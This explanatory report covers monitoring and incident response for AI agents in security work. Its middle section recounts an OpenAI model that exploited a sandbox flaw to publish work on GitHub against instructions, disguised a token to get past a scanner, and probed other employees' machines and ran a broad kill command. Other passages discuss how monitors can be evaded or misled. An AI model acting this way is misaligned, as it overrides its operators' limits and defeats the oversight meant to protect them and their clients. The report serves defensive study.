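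Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec. This helps narrow the search for violations, but most of these conversations may still contain none. For example, if 1% of other conversations contained a violation, about 2% of these would.

The judges also identified known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from the conversations alone, without a list of what to look for. Sheahan then tested the judges on a set with extra problem cases and compared their severity ratings with human experts' labels. GPT-5 was better at both finding and rating problems than the older model o3, which was better than o1. The work covers general ChatGPT conversations and doesn't test how well the method would find security failures.

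A search that starts from a change in the user's mood should find needless refusals fairly easily, because they annoy people. But an attacker also gets annoyed when a model correctly refuses to help, so the judge has to decide whether the complaint was justified. The search may miss false reassurance, which is more dangerous. If a model tells an analyst that a real intrusion is harmless, the analyst may thank it and close the alert. Sheahan's judges did find some problems that users hadn't noticed, but false reassurance might not cause the change in mood that starts the search. A security team could instead start from later evidence, such as alerts that analysts closed and then had to reopen.

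Sheahan uses mood only to find conversations worth examining and doesn't train models to improve it. This is wise, since a model trained to keep analysts happy might learn to tell them nothing is wrong.

### Pausing a long-running model

One case from 2026 shows most of the cycle in practice. In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry. The model could work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when staff began using the model under monitoring.

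OpenAI's existing tests had missed a change in behaviour. Earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user when they met a barrier in their sandbox, but the new model often kept looking for a way around it.

In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a method that greatly improved the result. Its instructions were to post results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox and then posted the work publicly on GitHub. As in a successful prompt injection, the model followed instructions in the material it was reading over those of the people in charge, although nobody meant to mislead it.

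OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-breaking entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak did little harm, but stopping an agent can't always undo what it has done. If the model had posted a client's unpatched vulnerability, attackers could have copied it in the same way.

In another task, the model noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the token, and wrote openly in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing so to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that approving actions one at a time wasn't enough, because a series of acceptable-looking steps could lead to something nobody would approve.

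OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It turned the observed failures into new tests. Doing better on these tests also led to safer behaviour in use, according to OpenAI.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, after finding that its models got worse at this as the work went on.
- It built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause the session, so that the user can examine the work and decide whether to continue.
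- It made the agent's actions, and the monitor's interventions, easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But some of the missed actions would worry a security team. In one case, the model connected to other machines belonging to its user, and tried to connect to those of other employees, without a good reason. In another, it ran a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop. Nothing happened, but only because the command timed out. On a client's production server, the same command could cause an outage.

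The replay also can't show exactly how much the safeguards improved. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model didn't always attempt the same action again.

OpenAI restored limited access, kept monitoring, and adjusted the deliberately cautious safeguards to interrupt users less often. On 20 July, several weeks after the model's return, it reported no serious circumvention since then. This result is encouraging, but it relies on the monitor having detected any circumvention. It also covers only this deployment, as the Hugging Face attack in the same month shows.

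### What to do after a failed check

OpenAI could pause its model because only its own staff were using it. A security firm whose agent fails during a client's test has to contain the damage first. If the agent logged in to the payment server, the firm should stop it, change any passwords it used, save the trajectory and tell the client. The client can then check the payment server's logs in case the agent's account is incomplete.

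The firm then has to decide how widely to stop work. One wrong login might come from an unclear instruction in a single job. But if the failure appeared just after a model update, the firm should return every agent to the previous version until it knows the cause. Removing a permission can be a useful middle course. For example, the agents could keep scanning but no longer be able to use passwords they find.

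The developers should keep some of the new tests out of training, as with a regression set. They should also be careful about using the monitor's output as a training reward, because a model might learn to avoid being flagged without giving up the underlying behaviour.

### Costs, privacy and interrupted work

Monitoring every tool-using trajectory requires a lot of extra computing, and OpenAI describes the cost for Astra as significant. An organisation with less money could concentrate on agents that can change systems and run less frequent checks on those that only read and summarise.

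Monitoring can also conflict with privacy. OpenAI has agreed to retain no data from some customers. It still monitors their work, but it can't always explain why it stopped a conversation, and the user can't resume it. If the monitor stops an agent investigating a break-in, the security team has to work out the reason from its own records during the emergency.

OpenAI warns that its checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including cyber defence, long-running tasks, and work with no obvious connection to security. The cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, but the increase doesn't show how much of the blocked activity came from attackers. OpenAI acknowledged that these safeguards could hinder honest users. A security team should therefore decide in advance who reviews a stopped task at night and which tool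 analysts can use in the meantime.

OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, so a lack of alerts from a monitor is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it used to be.

### When the developer sees nothing

A bank that runs its own copy of Foundation-Sec-8B has to do its own monitoring, and should begin with checks that don't need a language model. For example, a program can raise an alert whenever the agent connects to a system that isn't on the permitted list. This check takes little compute, and its false alarms will come mostly from mistakes in the list. The program should use network and system logs that the agent can't change.

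A second language model can look for problems that simple rules miss, such as a report of a test that never ran. Sheahan's results suggest that a small model would be worse at this than a large one. The monitor will read the same hostile logs as the agent, so a planted instruction could mislead both. The monitor should therefore have no tools or permissions of its own, and the simple rules should keep running regardless of its output.

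When the bank finds a failure, it can add the case to its private regression set, tighten the agent's permissions, or fine-tune its own copy. But Cisco can't correct the published model for a failure it doesn't know about, and other organisations will keep running the uncorrected version. The bank can help by sending Cisco a short example that reproduces the problem, with any confidential details replaced.
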